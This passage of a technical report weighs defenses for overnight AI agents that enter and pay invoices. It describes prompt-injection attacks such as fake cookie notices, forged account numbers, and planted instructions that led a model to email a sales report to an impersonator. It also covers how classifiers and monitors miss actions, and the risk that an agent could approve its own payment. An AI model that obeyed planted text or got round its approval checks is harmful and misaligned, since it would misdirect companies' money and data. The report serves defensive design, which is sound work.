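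Even when the plan is fixed in advance, an attacker can deceive the screen-reading model so that the software follows the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could send the agent to another website. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to verify the answer, but attacks got past both defenses. If a plan for invoices includes the step "enter the account number shown", the agent would also copy a forged number into the draft.

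### Checking values without a person

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tried to fix both weaknesses. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen covered and shows the planner only areas that outsiders can't write in, such as a program's toolbar. Fixed rules pick these areas using the accessibility tree, the description of a window's contents that screen readers use.

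If the planner needs a value from a covered area, the screen-reading model extracts it, but the planner can't read it or use it in a risky action until ordinary code has compared it with an expected value. A component that hasn't seen the extracted value works out the expected one from trusted sources, such as the user's instructions or contact book. For an invoice, the expected account number could come from earlier payments to the supplier. A forged invoice could make the comparison fail, but it couldn't change the expected number.

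Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with the version of CaMeL for computer use. In the first group of attacks, planted text claimed that a harmful step was necessary for the task. In the second, the text replaced a value the task needed, such as an email address. The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B, and an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

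| Test | Ordinary agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, harmful step (65 tasks) | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, replaced value (78 tasks) | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed despite a harmful step | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Tasks completed despite a replaced value | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Harmless desktop tasks completed (36 tasks) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
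| Harmless web tasks completed (99 tasks) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

Both designs stopped every attack, but on harmless work SA-CUA completed only about half as many tasks as the ordinary agent. CaMeL did far worse than its developers' results would suggest. Seip and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, using their own software and a fairly small planning model. Foerster and colleagues had found that success depends mostly on the planner. With GPT-5.6 Luna as planner, CaMeL's completion rate on the harmless web tasks rose to 19.2%, while SA-CUA's stayed at about half.

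Much of the work SA-CUA fails to complete depends on values that no trusted source can confirm, such as a new supplier's account number. An overnight agent should leave such a number for the clerk. On 160 hand-labeled screens, SA-CUA never exposed free text that an outsider could have written, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the items that were safe to show. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many with cached instructions.

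SA-CUA uncovers short items such as prices and dates, on the grounds that they are too limited to express an instruction. This shortcut would need changing for payments, because a false price can still cause a wrong payment. SA-CUA also doesn't prevent the agent from revealing confidential information.

Checking the request before the run starts would suit overnight work. If the task is too vague for SA-CUA to verify the values it will need, it prompts the user to make the task more specific. The clerk would get that question at six in the evening rather than at two in the morning.

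### Leaving the approval until morning

The agent can prepare a risky step, put it in a queue and go on with other work. When the person answers, the application should resume only what they approved, as OpenAI advises. For payments, the accounting program's list of drafts can serve as the queue. The agent then doesn't have to stay paused overnight, and it doesn't matter if the program logs it out.

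The queue should store the supplier, amount, account number and invoice rather than the screen position of a click, because the screen will have changed by morning. When the clerk approves, the application reads the values again, as in the approval gate described earlier. The agent must also skip anything that depends on the queued step. For example, an overnight email telling Hartley that the payment had gone out would be false.

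Queued requests should expire. By the time the clerk returns from a week's holiday, Hartley may have sent a corrected invoice, or a colleague may have paid the original by hand. Approving the old request could then pay the bill twice. Approvals should expire too, perhaps at the end of the day, in case the application can't carry them out at once. But if a time limit is too short, a missed request can lead to a late fee or a lost discount.

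The company has to decide who may approve the agent's payments and make sure the agent can't. If the application emails the approval request to the clerk, and the agent can read and answer that mailbox, the agent could approve its own payment, or an attacker could send a message that looks like the clerk's reply. The clerk should instead approve payments in a program that has its own login and that the agent's machine can't reach. For large payments, the company could require a second person's approval.

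Viewing tools can create a similar hole. The viewer in OpenAI's desktop sample has no password, so anyone with an account on the same computer can use it to control the desktop. OpenAI limits the sample to a trusted computer with one user and tells developers to require a login for each session in a deployed service.

### An automated reviewer in the clerk's place

A company that can't wait until morning for human sign-off can have a second model judge each risky action. The best-documented example is auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, before each action runs, a classifier checks it for risks such as mass deletion, data theft and malicious code. Actions it judges safe proceed. If it blocks an action, Claude has to find another approach.

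According to Samsen Knowledge, a collection of technical notes, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but is deliberately not shown Claude's reasoning, which might persuade the reviewer to approve. A separate detector scans what Claude reads for planted instructions. When it finds any, it adds a warning for Claude but doesn't stop the run, according to the third-party guide Claude Almanac.

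The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case before deciding. The website gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's error rates:

| Error | Examples tested | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action in real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed a real action that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
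| Allowed an invented attempt to steal data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Even so, the reviewer did much better than the people in Anthropic's planted-command test, and Anthropic found that the reviewer's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

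At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that submits 200 harmless actions in a night has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. One block usually does little harm, because Claude can try another way. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the session ends, according to Claude Almanac. The company then loses the rest of the night's work, but this is a reasonable way to fail closed because it limits how many times an agent can try to get past a refusal.

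As of November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode, but runs started from a script began in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who wants auto mode for a nightly job therefore has to select it.

Anthropic's software still checks the company's fixed "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier reviews an action. For an overnight run, "deny" is the better choice for payments, since nobody can answer an "ask". By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of that project. Anthropic warns that the classifier will block even routine work elsewhere in the company until someone adds those places to the settings.

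The payroll company Gusto also restricts its agents before the reviewer gets involved. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto describes sending agents' requests through a controlled gateway, so the agents have narrow permissions.

A reviewer that reads only the request can miss what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One deployed a project but overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but deleted three tables. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and showing the reviewer a short report of the effects. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

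The invoice company could do something similar with a test copy of its accounting program. The agent would release the payments there first, and the application would compare the money that left each account with the invoices. This would be harder than testing a command, because few companies keep an up-to-date copy of their accounting system.

Auto mode's design is also harder to apply to agents that work from screenshots than to coding agents. A command shows the reviewer what the agent wants to run, but a click's coordinates don't show what the agent wants to click. The reviewer would need the screenshot, which can contain the same planted text that misled the agent. Actions that name the control instead of giving coordinates avoid this problem.

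Google's safety service is the closest equivalent among the computer-use tools. When it requires confirmation, an overnight application should queue the action. Under OpenAI's guides, such decisions are left to the developer's application.

Independent developers have also built reviewers. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its reviewer blocked none of 50 harmless actions in its default setting but 18 of 50 (36%) in its strictest. Blocking that much ordinary work would stop most overnight runs.

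### One night's invoices under three set-ups

Suppose the agent has 40 invoices to enter and takes 200 screenshots in the process. The company could run it in one of three ways:

- **Classifier off.** The agent releases payments itself.
- **Classifier on, run stops.** The agent releases payments itself, but the application ends the run at the first flag.
- **Classifier on, payments queued.** The application sets a flagged invoice aside and continues with the next one. The agent can only save drafts, and the clerk releases them in the morning.

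The last two need a detector that sends its warning to the application, such as Google's or one the company runs itself. Anthropic's classifiers steer Claude instead, so the application might never receive a warning.

On one night, the 12th invoice contains planted text that tells the agent to pay a different account. On another night, the 25th invoice is genuine, but the detector flags the line "Please reply to confirm receipt". The table uses the same invented figures as before. The agent follows 7% of the planted instructions it reads, the detector catches 60% of them, and the clerk notices 60% of wrong payments.

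| Outcome | Classifier off | Classifier on, run stops | Classifier on, payments queued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the planted text causes a wrong payment | 7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Invoices not entered if the detector catches the planted text | No detector | 29 | 1 |
| Invoices not entered after the false alarm | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Payments released overnight | All | Those before the flag | None |

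The second set-up is safer than the first but wastes a lot of work. If *f* is the false-positive rate and *n* the number of harmless screens, the agent gets through an average of

(1 − *f*) × [1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ] ÷ *f*

screens before a false alarm stops it or the work runs out. At the 0.34% rate of OpenAI's old monitor, that is about 145 of 200, so the clerk would find about 11 of the 40 invoices unentered on an average morning. An outsider could also stop the work every night by sending one suspicious email.

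The third set-up also fails closed, but only for the flagged invoice. At the same false-positive rate, it would set aside fewer than one harmless invoice a night. The application has to start a new conversation with the model after each flag, because otherwise the planted text would stay in the history while the agent enters the next invoice. If the detector stops responding, the application should treat every invoice as flagged, which amounts to ending the run.

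Much of the third set-up's protection comes from the queue. With the classifier off and the queue in place, the chance of a wrong payment would be 2.8%, the same as in the second set-up, and no false alarm would stop anything. A company that keeps the queue can therefore more easily defend turning the classifier off. But the 2.8% depends on how often the clerk notices wrong payments. If the clerk noticed only 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test of programmers, the chance would be about 6% without the classifier and 2.4% with it. The account-number comparison would help in either case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

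The queue protects only against actions that go through it. Seip and colleagues also ran ten difficult attacks through Anthropic's computer-use interface with its classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times emailed a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. A queue for payments wouldn't have stopped either email, so the company should also queue the agent's outgoing messages or give it a mailbox that can't send messages.
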